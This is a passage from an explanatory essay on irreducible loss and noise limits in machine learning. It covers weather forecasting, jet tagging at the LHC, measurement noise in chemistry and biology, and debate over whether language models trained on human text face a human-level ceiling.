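But the exponent would also shrink without a floor. Forecast errors level off once all skill is gone, at about the same ceiling for good and poor models, so the difference between models disappears as they approach it. The models had also trained only on single six-hour steps. More compute made them better at that task, which doesn't necessarily make them better at a chain of 40 steps. Subramanian and colleagues found that a short final phase of training on four-step forecasts lowered the errors at longer lead times, so part of the ten-day error in single-step models is reducible.

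None of the three weather studies therefore locates an atmospheric floor, but they do give an upper limit for a narrow task. The irreducible loss for predicting ERA5 six hours ahead, from one state on a grid of about 28 km, is no higher than the best loss these models reached on unseen years. This limit applies to predicting ERA5, which contains errors of its own, rather than the atmosphere itself. The irreducible loss could also be lower for a model that received earlier states or finer detail.

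Estimating the floor for a ten-day forecast from scaling curves would take a different experiment. The models would have to train on ten-day targets, and each variable would need its own fitted curve with a constant term. The experiment would also need enough weather data that large models did not train on the same days a dozen times. Climate simulations could supply thousands of extra years, but the fitted floor would then describe the simulator, as it does in a twin experiment.

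## Particle jets: one limit estimated in different ways

Particle physicists can simulate billions of training examples, and they have used several methods to estimate the limit on a single prediction task: identifying what produced a jet, which is a narrow spray of particles. Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN produce quarks and gluons, each of which turns into a jet before it can reach a detector. A heavy particle such as a top quark also produces a single jet if it moves fast enough, because its decay products stay close together. The classifier, called a tagger, makes its prediction from the particles that the detector records.

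Detectors don't observe the particle that started a jet, and different particles can leave similar sprays. A top quark usually decays into three quarks, so its jet tends to have three dense cores. Ordinary jets, which start from a light quark or a gluon, usually have one. But an ordinary jet can also radiate energetic particles at wide angles and end up with three cores. Larkoski (2026), in *More QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning*, estimates that each such emission makes the jet about ten times rarer. An ordinary jet with three cores can look the same as a top quark's jet, so even the best tagger makes mistakes.

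### The best possible tagger

Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector could count only the cores:

| Cores in the jet | Share of top jets | Share of ordinary jets | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| Two | 30% | 19% | 1.6 |
| One | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the pattern in a top jet divided by its probability in an ordinary jet. A tagger that accepts only three-core jets keeps 60% of the top jets and lets through one ordinary jet in 100, which physicists call a background rejection of 100. Any other rule that keeps 60% of the top jets must replace some three-core jets with jets that have a lower ratio, so it lets through more ordinary ones. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result that the best classifier accepts cases in order of their likelihood ratio.

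The same ratio gives the irreducible log loss. If the two kinds of jet are equally common, a three-core jet is a top jet with probability 60/61, or 98%. A tagger that predicts the correct probability for each pattern has an average loss of 0.35 nats, the lowest possible for any tagger that uses only the number of cores.

A real jet contains about 30 to 50 particles, each with its own momentum and direction, so nobody can write out such a table. Researchers have to estimate the limit indirectly.

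### Floors that move with the inputs

One method is to extrapolate a loss curve. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (Vigl, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) used JetClass, a public collection of simulated jets with ten possible origins and 100 million training examples. For each amount of data, the researchers trained networks large enough to overfit and kept the version with the lowest loss on unseen jets. The loss then hardly depended on network size, and they could fit it as a floor plus a power law in the number of jets. They repeated this with four sets of inputs. The last column below follows from their fitted curves.

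| Inputs | Fitted floor (nats) | Data exponent | Loss at 100 million jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features of up to 40 particles | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| 21 features of up to 10 particles | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 21 features of up to 40 particles | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 21 features of up to 128 particles | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

Guessing at random among ten origins gives a loss of 2.30 nats. The three features are a particle's momentum and two angles. The larger set also includes the type of particle and how far its path passes from the collision point. That distance helps reveal a bottom quark, one of the products of a top decay, because the particles it forms travel a short way before they decay.

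The simulated collisions, the labels and the network design were the same in every row. Giving the network more features of the same 40 particles cut the floor by more than half, so the floor depends on the inputs, as the definition of irreducible loss requires. Going from 40 particles to 128 made almost no difference, and the uncertainties on those two floors overlap. This makes sense because the average jet in the collection has only about 40 particles and the network received the most energetic ones first.

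The exponent barely changed, so richer inputs lower the loss at any amount of data without making the curve much steeper. With 128 particles, about a quarter of the loss at 100 million jets is still reducible, but halving the reducible part would take over 20 times as many jets.

The exact value of 0.74 is uncertain because a fitted floor can trade off against the exponent, as it did for the driving models. The gap between the rows is much more certain. Even if the three-feature network had no floor and its loss kept falling at the rate the curve has at 100 million jets, it would need tens of billions of times more data to reach the 0.42 nats that the fullest inputs already give.

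*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) tests the same idea by discarding information deliberately. One network compressed each jet into a short list of numbers, without seeing the labels, and small classifiers then had to name the origin from the list alone. As the list grew from 8 numbers to 128, the loss that the classifiers could reach fell, while the curves kept the same general shape. The paper also orders the quantities involved:

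best loss from the raw detector readout ≤ best loss from the tagger's inputs ≤ fitted floor.

The first step holds because a tagger's inputs are only a summary of the readout. The second step holds if the fit is accurate, because a given type of network may not find the best predictor even with unlimited data.

### Synthetic jets with known probabilities

The other main method avoids extrapolation by creating jets whose probabilities are known. Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, did this for top jets and ordinary jets from JetClass:

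1. Divide the possible momenta and directions into bins, so that a jet becomes a sequence of tokens, like a sentence.
2. Train transformers on the two kinds of jet to predict each particle from the higher-momentum ones before it.
3. Generate new jets. The probability of each is the product of the probabilities of its particles, so its likelihood ratio is known exactly.
4. Train ordinary taggers on the generated jets and compare them with the likelihood ratio.

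When set to keep half the top jets, the best taggers had a background rejection of about 550, compared with about 3,300 for the likelihood ratio. Increasing the training set from one million to ten million jets of each kind helped only a little. The taggers matched the optimum when they were given just the first one or two particles, but began to fall behind with more than five. Geuskens and colleagues concluded that current taggers fail to capture the full complexity of jets.

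That conclusion holds for the generated jets, but it applies to JetClass only if the generator hasn't made the two kinds of jet easier to separate than they really are. Geuskens and colleagues checked that a classifier could not easily distinguish generated jets from the binned jets used in training, and argued that small differences would not change the result.

### Testing one generator on another's jets

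Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, built an improved token-based generator and found an even larger gap, more than a factor of ten in rejection over a wide range of settings. They then tried a flow model, which gradually turns random noise into a realistic jet without using bins and also gives a probability for every jet. On the flow model's jets, a leading tagger came within a factor of two of the optimum.

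To find out which generator was giving the wrong estimate, they introduced the SURF (surrogate reference) method. They trained the flow model on JetClass, drew new jets from it, and trained the token model on those. The flow model's probabilities are known, so the best possible separation of its jets could be calculated, unlike that of the JetClass jets. The token model's likelihood ratio implied far better separation than this limit. An ordinary tagger's result was close to the limit.

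A generator with small errors can greatly exaggerate the limit. Pang and colleagues illustrate this with two bell-curve distributions in ten dimensions, whose averages differ by 1 in every dimension, and then move each average 0.1 further from the other in each dimension. Given one point from an original distribution and one from its shifted copy, the best possible classifier would tell them apart only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But at an efficiency of 50%, the shift raises the rejection between the two classes from about 1,300 to about 13,500. Top jets and ordinary jets are also very different from each other, so their estimated limit is similarly sensitive to small errors.

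Those errors most likely come from overfitting, though Pang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. The token model's loss on its training jets soon fell below its loss on unseen ones, while the flow model's two losses stayed close. When the team trained the token model on fewer jets, the rejection it implied grew by orders of magnitude. A model that has partly memorised its training jets assigns them sharp peaks of probability. The exact likelihood ratio uses those peaks, but a tagger has trouble learning such fine detail.

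The SURF test is strong evidence against the token model because it works even if the flow model's jets are an imperfect copy of JetClass. It is weaker evidence about the limit for JetClass itself, which depends on how good the copy is. A classifier shown one jet from each source could identify the flow model's jet 67% of the time for ordinary jets and 77% for top jets. Pang and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the flow model smoothed away real differences that a better tagger could use. Both their study and the earlier one used only momenta and angles, and adding particle types and track distances would change the limit.

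### Other jets and an estimate from theory

In *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, Koller and Reyes-González (2026) extended the token-based method to jets from W bosons, Z bosons and Higgs bosons that decay into two gluons. The gap remained large for top jets but was much smaller for the others, and in some cases nearly closed. Koller and Reyes-González suggest that the W, Z and Higgs jets look more like ordinary ones, so they contain less information that a tagger could fail to use.

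The result also fits Pang and colleagues' explanation. If the two bell curves start much closer together, with a rejection of about 6, the same outward shifts raise the rejection to about 19, a threefold exaggeration instead of a tenfold one. A generator with similar flaws for every kind of jet would therefore produce the largest false gap for top jets, which are the easiest to separate.

Koller and Reyes-González offer one piece of evidence against overfitting. The training curves they show, for top and Higgs jets, have none of its usual signs. But they agree that the estimated limit can depend on the generator, and they say their main aim is to compare types of jet rather than to fix a definitive value.

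Larkoski declines to take sides and instead estimates the rejection from the theory of quarks and gluons. To pass for a top jet, an ordinary jet that contains a bottom quark has to split twice. The total mass must come out near that of the top quark, and the mass of the other two pieces near that of the W boson. Larkoski puts the probability at about

0.006 × (relative width of the top-mass window) × (relative width of the W-mass window).

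The rejection is about 1,000 with both windows at 40% of the mass, and about 10,000 with both at 13%. The calculation ignores later radiation and detector effects, and replaces several smooth functions with 1. It shows that both sides' numbers are physically reasonable, but it is too rough to distinguish between 550 and 3,300.

For now, the flow-based estimate is better supported for top jets, because the token-based generator failed a test with a known answer. The SURF method would give a firmer limit if it used a flow model whose jets a classifier could not distinguish from those in JetClass.

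### How near saturation is

Studies of larger datasets differ on how much further scaling can help. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026) found that the gains from scaling level off early. They used an encoder to replace each particle with one of 32,768 codes, then trained transformers on about 180 million real jets recorded by the LHC's CMS detector to predict each particle in a jet from the ones before it.

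| | Jets | Text (Chinchilla study, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when guessing at random (nats per token) | 10.40 | 10.37 |
| Fitted floor | 7.19 | 1.69 |
| Difference, or "learnable window" | 3.20 | 8.68 |
| Equally likely choices left at the floor | 1,330 | 5 |

A network with only 25,000 parameters already covered 98.4% of the window for jets, and one more than 3,000 times larger covered most of the rest. A fit of loss against the amount of data gave almost the same floor, but this is weak confirmation because Amram and colleagues fixed the floor in that fit at the lowest measured loss. They did so because, with the floor left as a free parameter, the fit put it above a loss the model had already reached.

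They suggest several reasons for the high floor. About 99.5% of the jets are ordinary, and their radiation is largely random. Listing particles by momentum also mixes up the jet's branches, so knowing one particle may not help much in predicting the next. The codes may also be finer than the detector can resolve. If so, part of the floor is measurement noise that coarser codes would remove. The comparison with text therefore depends partly on the encoder.

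Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, found no clear floor in the loss at the scales they trained. They trained transformers on about a billion jets from seven datasets to choose among 210 labels, and fitted a curve to the losses of 136 small runs. They then trained five larger models, using up to 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit, and the curve predicted every loss to within 1%. Any floor from zero to about 0.2 nats fits the data about equally well. The largest model's loss was 0.758 nats, so most of it is reducible if the power law continues to hold.

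Uslu and colleagues argue that earlier studies, whose datasets were about a tenth the size of theirs, may have had too little data. They also cite the gap reported by Geuskens and colleagues as evidence that taggers remain well above the limit, but Pang and colleagues attribute that gap to the generator.

The disagreement between the two classification studies may be smaller than it looks. Uslu and colleagues fitted a data exponent of 0.059 with a floor near zero, while Vigl and colleagues fitted 0.22 with a floor of 0.32. But at 100 million jets, Vigl and colleagues' curve has a slope of 0.053 on logarithmic axes, almost the same as Uslu and colleagues' curve. The labels and networks differ, so the match could be a coincidence. The two fits could also describe similar behaviour and divide it differently between floor and exponent. More data would only slowly distinguish a curve with a floor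 from one without. At a billion jets, Vigl and colleagues' curve gives a loss of 0.381, while continuing from 100 million jets at the same slope, without a floor, gives 0.373.

Saturation in generating jets doesn't imply saturation in classifying them, either. The jets in Amram and colleagues' collection have 49 particles on average, so a floor of 7.19 nats per particle comes to about 350 nats per jet. Identifying which of ten origins a jet has takes at most 2.3 nats. The smallest network missed 1.6% of the window, which is 0.05 nats per particle, or 2.5 nats per jet. An improvement that looks negligible on the loss curve could therefore contain all the information about a jet's origin. Similarly, the last few bits of a photograph's pixel loss can contain the information about what it shows. Amram and colleagues raise the related possibility that rare features of ordinary jets contribute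 little to the generative loss but matter a great deal for tagging.

The largest classification studies come from ATLAS, another LHC detector. Their task is different: to identify the type of quark or other particle that produced a narrower jet. CERN's *ATLAS scales up AI for jet physics and reveals flavour-tagging scaling laws* reports that performance kept improving as the number of simulated jets rose to 7.7 billion, with no sign of levelling off. The article notes that sensor spacing sets a resolution limit that no analysis can overcome, but concludes that tagging algorithms are still far from that limit.

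A straight loss curve is poor evidence of how far the loss is from its floor, though. *How to scale your HEP ML models* includes an artificial problem in which random noise fixes the lowest possible squared error at exactly 0.01. Over most of the useful range, the best loss for each amount of compute followed a pure power law. The curve visibly flattened only when the loss had almost reached the floor. A fit to that last stretch gave a floor of 0.0101, while fitting one formula to all the runs gave 0.011, 10% too high. The paper also reports on taggers trained on a collection of about 11 billion ATLAS jets. Their losses were still on the straight stretch, so the paper gives no reliable floor for them, and the limit could be far below the current loss or fairly close to it.

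### Simulated jets and real ones

Apart from Amram and colleagues' study, which used CMS recordings, these results come mainly from simulation. Gonçalves (2026), in *Scaling Particle-Level Foundation Models on Real Heavy-Ion Collision Data*, describes the field's large general-purpose models as trained mainly on simulated events or proton–proton collisions. Taggers need simulation because their training requires labels, and nobody can see which particle started a jet in a real collision. Researchers can train a generator on real recordings, as Amram and colleagues did, but they can't use those recordings to measure directly how often a tagger is right.

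A floor fitted to simulated jets is therefore a property of the simulator. JetClass uses a fast, simplified detector simulation, while ATLAS uses a full simulation of its own detector. Vigl and colleagues note that performance levels off at a smaller scale on JetClass than in the ATLAS study, and suggest that the simplified simulation may itself limit tagging by leaving out useful detail. The difference in tasks could also explain the earlier plateau. Training the same tagger on the same collisions, once with the fast simulation and once with the full one, would distinguish between the two explanations.

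Even a full simulation can differ from the real detector. Physicists must calibrate taggers before using them on real data, and CERN lists as an open question whether the predicted gains will remain after calibration. Physicists also cannot measure the noise in a real jet by recording it again, as a laboratory can with a stable sample, because each collision happens only once.

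## Noise limits measured by repeating laboratory experiments

A chemist can often measure the same substance more than once and estimate the noise from the scatter of the readings, without any model. Suppose two independent instruments each have an error with variance σ². The difference between their readings includes both errors, so its variance is 2σ². If two such thermometers have a root-mean-square difference of 1.4 °C, each has a typical error of about 1 °C.

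If a thermometer's readings have independent errors of 1 °C RMS, two readings of the same temperature differ by about 1.4 °C RMS because both contain errors. A model that predicted every true temperature exactly would have an RMS error of only 1 °C, since the only error would be in the reading it was compared with. Li, Zrimec and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise*, discuss earlier work that treated a repeat of the experiment as the best possible model, which puts the lowest mean squared error at 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. In their simulations, trained models had lower errors than this supposed limit.

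### The ceiling on R²

Biologists and chemists often score models by R², the share of the variance in the measured values that a model explains:

R² = 1 − (average squared error)/(variance of the measured values).

If each measured value is the true value plus an independent error, no model's expected squared error can be below the variance of those errors. Therefore

R² ≤ 1 − (noise variance)/(observed variance).

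Li and colleagues estimated this limit for predictions of the temperatures at which enzymes work best. From enzymes with several published measurements, they estimated the noise at 7.84 °C. The values for all 5,343 enzymes had a standard deviation of 16.32 °C. Squaring both figures gives the variances, so the ceiling on R² is 1 − 61.5/266.3, or 0.77.

The best model that used only an enzyme's protein sequence reached 0.42. Adding the source organism's optimal growth temperature raised this to 0.56 for the 2,917 enzymes where that temperature was available. Much of the shortfall therefore came from a missing input, as it did for the jet taggers that saw only three features per particle. The ceiling assumes that the inputs fully determine the true value. If they don't, the irreducible loss is higher than the noise floor.

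The ceiling also depends on which samples are in the dataset. When Li and colleagues removed doubtful records, the noise fell from 7.84 to 7.22 °C and the ceiling rose from 0.79 to 0.86. By the formula, the lower noise explains only about half of that rise. The rest came from the wider range of temperatures among the remaining enzymes.

### Noise in training labels and in test labels

In *Characterizing Uncertainty in Machine Learning for Chemistry*, Heid, McGill and colleagues (2023) tested the claim, sometimes made by chemists, that a model cannot be more accurate than its training data. They calculated energies for 7.9 million molecules from a simple additive rule, so every value was exact. They then added random errors of 1 kcal/mol to the training values and trained networks on increasing amounts of data.

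The networks' error kept falling as the training data grew when measured against exact test values, but levelled off at 1 kcal/mol when the test values had the same 1 kcal/mol of noise. Some training labels are too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancel when a model fits one rule to many molecules. If the labels of 100 similar molecules each have an independent error of 1 kcal/mol, the error of their average is only 0.1 kcal/mol. But a test compares each prediction with a single label, so that label's error doesn't average out.

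If the model's own error is m and the test noise is σ, the measured RMS error is √(m² + σ²). With σ = 1:

| Model's error against the truth | Measured error |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 |
| 0 | 1 |

Improving a model fivefold, from 0.5 to 0.1, improves its measured score by only 10%.

Kolmar and Grulke found the same pattern in eight chemical datasets, ranging from quantum calculations to animal toxicity, in *The effect of noise on the predictive limit of QSAR models* (2021). They added increasing amounts of noise to the training and test values. For random forests predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, each unit of added noise raised the error by 0.41 units when measured against the noisy test values, but by only 0.03 when measured against the original ones. The original values also contained experimental errors, so they only approximated the true values.

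A test on real data needs some labels that are more accurate than the rest. Vermeire and Green (2020), in *Transfer learning for solvation free energies*, predicted the energy change when a molecule moves from a gas into a solvent. Their model's RMS error was 0.44 kcal/mol on randomly chosen test data. They then selected 629 combinations of molecule and solvent with at least three measurements that agreed closely, and retrained the model without them. Its RMS error on this set was 0.14 kcal/mol, so the squared error was 90% lower. Vermeire and Green conclude that most of the original error was noise in the test data. However, substances that chemists have measured many times are probably also easier to predict, which may explain some of the drop.

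### Averaging repeated readings

Averaging n independent readings divides the noise variance by n. For gene activity in yeast, Li and colleagues found a ceiling on R² of 0.9 or lower when each value was an average over five experiments or fewer, and above 0.99 with 100 or more. A single-experiment noise variance of 0.56 times the true variance reproduces both figures:

| Experiments averaged | Ceiling on R² |
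|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

The yeast grew under different conditions in different experiments, so averaging removed real variation as well as noise. A model scored on a gene's typical activity has an easier task than one scored on its activity in a particular experiment. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) derives a similar law for how much repeated measurements should raise the best possible accuracy of a clinical prediction.

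Neuroscientists use repeated recordings to calculate a "noise ceiling" for models of brain activity, but the result depends on the method. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) analysed four common estimators in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* and found that existing methods set the ceiling too low in different settings. A model can then seem to have reached the limit when it could still improve.

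### How noisy are solubility measurements?

Researchers who predict solubility, the largest amount of a substance that will dissolve in a given liquid at a given temperature, have disagreed about the same question. Chemists express solubility as log S, the base-10 logarithm of the concentration in moles per litre, so a difference of 0.3 in log S means the concentrations differ by about a factor of two.

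Researchers who predict solubility have long cited disagreements between laboratories of 0.6 to 0.8 log units, or a factor of four to six, as the limit on any model's accuracy. Attia, Burns and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty* that their models have nearly reached the noise limit. On one test collection, two models of different design both had an RMS error of 0.83 log units. For 34 solutions that appeared in more than one source, the RMS disagreement between sources was 0.75 log units.

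The 34 solutions contain only eight dissolved substances, so they are a small basis for a limit. The average standard deviation between sources was 0.34, so a few very large disagreements probably produced most of the 0.75. If 0.75 is the gap between two sources, the error of one source is about 0.53. Noise of that size would account for about 40% of the models' squared error.

Attia and colleagues also note that the two models' predictions correlated more strongly with each other (0.81) than with the measurements (about 0.65). They take this as a sign that noise in the test data is hiding the models' real accuracy. But two models at the noise limit would both predict the true values, so they should agree almost perfectly, whereas a correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variance unshared. Models trained on the same data can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

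Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *DISSOLVR*, likewise treat 0.6 to 0.8 as the limit and call published results that beat it physically implausible. But they also describe the figure as an upper bound on the true noise, so an error below it is not implausible.

The same group, with two new co-authors, abandoned that limit in a benchmark of 101,535 measurements covering 1,327 dissolved substances and 206 solvents. In *SC3* (2026), Ramani, Arora and colleagues estimated the noise as follows:

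1. Treat papers that seem to report the same measurements as one source.
2. For each source, fit a smooth curve of solubility against temperature.
3. Where the curves from two sources cover the same temperatures, average the gap between them.
4. Average the result over 481 combinations of substance and solvent.

The mean disagreement was 0.106 log units, or a factor of about 1.3. The median was only 0.046, so a minority of large disagreements pulled the mean up.

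### Comparing like with like

Ramani and colleagues tested 31 models, from simple physical equations to a language model with 3 billion parameters. An ensemble of decision trees using standard chemical descriptors performed best on Bronze, their broadest set of carefully checked labels. The ensemble's error on substances absent from the training data was 0.561, which they describe as about five times the noise.

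That ratio exaggerates the gap because it divides an RMS error by a mean disagreement, and an RMS gives large errors more weight than a mean does. The mean disagreement also includes errors from two sources, while a model's score depends on the error in one label. The table shows how much the choice of statistic matters.

| Measure of noise | log S | Best model's error as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
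| Mean gap between two sources | 0.106 | 5.3 |
| RMS gap between two sources | 0.182 | 3.1 |
| RMS error of one source, from that gap | 0.129 | 4.4 |
| RMS scatter of the sources behind the Bronze labels | 0.102 | 5.5 |
| RMS error of one source, with unreliable sources included | 0.252 | 2.2 |

The fourth row is the closest match to the model's score because it is an RMS figure for the same labels. Bronze excludes the 12 combinations whose sources disagreed by more than 0.5, so its noise is lower than in the full set. The factor of five therefore holds, although the published comparison was unfair. The match isn't exact, because the model's score weights every solvent equally and about a quarter of the Bronze rows have no estimate of scatter.

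Ramani and colleagues also say that their noise figure is about six times smaller than the conventional one. The conventional figures, 0.6 to 0.8, are mostly standard deviations, so they should be compared with the error of a single source. That error is 0.129 without the unreliable sources, which is about five to six times smaller, and 0.252 with them, which is only two to three times smaller. The researchers identified those sources by how far they disagreed with the others, so removing them was bound to reduce the measured disagreement. The lower figure suits a benchmark whose labels leave out the same sources, but it is too optimistic for published solubility data in general.

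Even at 0.252, noise would make up only a fifth of the best model's squared error. Gold, the subset of Bronze whose sources agree most closely, provides a separate check. If test noise were the main problem, errors should be lower on Gold, as they were on the well-measured compounds in Vermeire and Green. But the language model's error rose from 0.714 on Bronze to 0.785 on Gold, and the error of Chemprop, a network that represents molecules as graphs, rose from 0.688 to 0.802. Gold contains fewer substances, which may happen to be harder to predict, but these results suggest that solubility models have not reached the noise limit.

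### Why the learning curves flatten

Ramani and colleagues trained four models on seven fractions of the data, from 5% to all of it, and fitted a power law plus a constant floor to the errors. They report that the fitted floors lie 0.28 to 0.77 above the measured noise, although one entry in their full results reaches 0.80. They conclude that the models are limited by how they represent molecules rather than by a lack of data.

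Both ends of that range come from Gold, where error barely changed with the amount of data, so the fits are not very informative. The noise figure for Gold in this comparison, 0.008, is far below the 0.037 scatter of its sources. Repeated Gold rows at nearly the same temperature probably have almost the same averaged label, which would make them agree automatically. Without Gold, the gaps run from 0.29 to 0.66, so the fitted floors remain well above the noise.

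The flat curves show that more data of the same kind would barely improve these models. However, the 61,403 training rows cover only 1,144 dissolved substances, because each substance appears in several solvents and at many temperatures. The researchers seem to have drawn rows at random within each solvent. If so, a fifth of the data already averages more than ten rows per substance, and larger fractions add few new substances. The curves are therefore weak evidence of how much measuring new substances would improve the models.

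Another of their experiments suggests that more varied data would help, as it did for the forecasting model Panda. They trained a network first on about a million solvation energies from quantum-chemistry calculations, covering 11,029 dissolved substances, and then on the solubility data. With all values taken at 25 °C, its error in unfamiliar solvents was 0.570, compared with 0.684 for an identical network trained on solubility alone. The descriptors were the same, so the improvement came from the extra data. On Gold, though, the extra training did not help once the network had all the solubility data.

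Switching from lists of molecular fragments to chemical descriptors also cut the error on Bronze from 0.766 to 0.593, with the same training data and the same type of decision-tree model. The evidence supports the claim that the remaining error is mostly not measurement noise, but it doesn't show how much of that error comes from poor representation of the molecules and how much from too few substances.

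### Errors that laboratories share

Comparing results from different laboratories reveals only the errors that the laboratories don't share. Suppose every measurement of a substance contains the same shared error, typically 0.3 log units, and each laboratory adds an independent error of typically 0.1. Two laboratories' results will then typically differ by only 0.14, although each is typically about 0.32 from the true value. Averaging results from more laboratories brings the typical error closer to 0.3 but not below it.

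Attia and colleagues say that errors in solubility measurements are typically systematic. A solid can crystallise in several forms that dissolve to different extents, or it may contain water or impurities. If every laboratory tests the same wrong form, their results will agree. Kolmar and Grulke describe this kind of error as very hard, perhaps impossible, to detect statistically.

Repeated experiments can understate error when laboratories share methods. Attia and colleagues cite a study in which 12 laboratories used standardised materials and collection methods, yet differences in data analysis alone produced a standard deviation of up to 0.74. If the laboratories had also used the same method of analysis, that scatter would have disappeared, whether or not the method was right.

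Copied data creates false agreement more directly. Ramani and colleagues found 86 values that two or more papers reported identically. They also merged sources whose curves differed by less than 0.01 log units, assuming these were copies. Without this merging, the mean disagreement would have been 0.091. With a cut-off of 0.02, it would have been 0.127, but a cut-off that high probably also merges results from laboratories that really did agree.

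A noise ceiling estimated from repeated experiments can come out too high if the repeats share a measurement. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examines how well anyone could predict which problems a language model will get better at solving after further training. The paper repeats the training and compares each problem's gain across runs, where the gain is the score after training minus the baseline score before it. If R is the reliability of the average gain, meaning the share of its variance that is not specific to particular runs, no prediction made beforehand can be expected to correlate with the average gain above √R. The main estimate of this ceiling was 0.89, but it fell to 0.80 with independent baselines. A likely reason is that when every run uses the same baseline, an error in that score shifts all the gains for that problem together and looks like a real effect.

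A model can learn an error that laboratories share if the error follows a pattern. If every laboratory overestimates the solubility of acids, a model can learn to do the same, and it will score well while being wrong about the substances. But if the shared error varies haphazardly from one substance to the next, a model has no practical way to predict it for a new substance. The resulting loss looks like a failure of the model, and it could account for some of the gap in the solubility benchmark. Repeating the same procedure would not show whether it does, but measuring samples with a confirmed crystal form by a different method could.

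## The human ceiling argued for text

A model trained on solubility measurements can learn the errors that laboratories share. Many people similarly expect that a language model, which learns by predicting what people write, will learn what people know, along with their mistakes, and then stop improving.

### The case for a ceiling

The best-known version of this argument comes from David Silver, who helped create the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities, but argue that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" on many important tasks.

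They give three reasons. AI developers have already used most of the best human data, or soon will. Existing text doesn't contain the theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover. A model that learns from human reasoning also inherits its errors. One trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and people moved beyond such explanations only by testing ideas against the world.

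Silver and Sutton describe a second ceiling, which applies when human raters score a model's answers. If the raters judge an action before seeing its consequences, the model cannot discover strategies that they underrate. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, gives the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators were sure the move was a mistake, but it proved key to winning the game.

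Sutton was blunter in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*). Silver and Sutton have since founded companies based on learning from experience. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Sutton co-founded Oak Lab and now says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

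### A floor on loss and a ceiling on ability

The argument often merges two claims. The first is that no predictor can have a lower average loss than the entropy of human writing given the preceding text, which is true by the definition of irreducible loss. The second is that a model trained to predict human writing cannot do anything better than people can, which does not follow from the first.

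Suppose a quiz website has questions with two possible answers. Every writer gets each question right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A model has to predict the next writer's answer. The best it can do is give the right answer a probability of 70%, for an average loss of 0.88 bits.

If this model answers questions by drawing at random from its predictions, it is right 70% of the time, like the writers. If it always gives the answer it assigns the higher probability, it is right every time. The loss is at the floor in both cases, so the floor doesn't determine how well the model can answer.

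### Predicting can be harder than writing

Reaching the floor can also take abilities that no writer has. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two primes. Someone can write a line by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which is far harder for large numbers. The product determines the primes, so their irreducible loss is close to zero, far below the loss of any human predictor.

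Scientific papers are a more realistic example. Researchers write a results section by reporting what happened, but predicting that section in advance means working out how the experiment would end. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 essay, describes doctors recording the symptoms of a new disease they don't understand. They can write "spikes a fever" just by reading a thermometer, but a model needs some theory of the disease to reliably predict those words from the earlier notes.

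In passages where the writer is partly reporting measurements, Sutton's distinction between what a person would say and what will happen largely disappears. When a doctor is about to record a patient's temperature, the best prediction of the doctor's next sentence depends on a prediction of that temperature.

Patel argued that a model predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) is predicting what comes next. Sutton replied that a token is what the model should say, not how the world will respond. A language model learns from text it cannot influence, so it never sees the consequences of its own actions during this training. But a weather model also learns from a fixed record, and it clearly predicts what will happen. Sutton's objection is therefore mainly about learning without acting, and it applies to recorded physical data too. Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An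 AI's Job, Not Its Species*, adds that people are predictors in a similar sense, because the brain predicts its next sense data.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but not that any model will improve that far. He says that GPT models won't factor large numbers. A critic commenting on the post points out that the ideal solution to a training task reveals little about what a real system will learn. The hard passages may also make up only a small share of the loss, as pedestrians do in driving video.

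### People against language models

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read web passages one token at a time and guess each next token. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by today's standards, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

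Some of the gap came from the format, because tokens can be odd fragments of words, which people rarely think about. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, the gap narrowed considerably.

Guessing the most likely token also differs from minimising log loss, which language models are trained to do. People cannot write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers used an indirect test. They showed 54 people two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by the smallest GPT-2 model, and asked how likely each was to be real. They estimated from 1,640 comparisons that people have a higher loss than that model. This result is less certain because participants could choose from only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring hard to understand.

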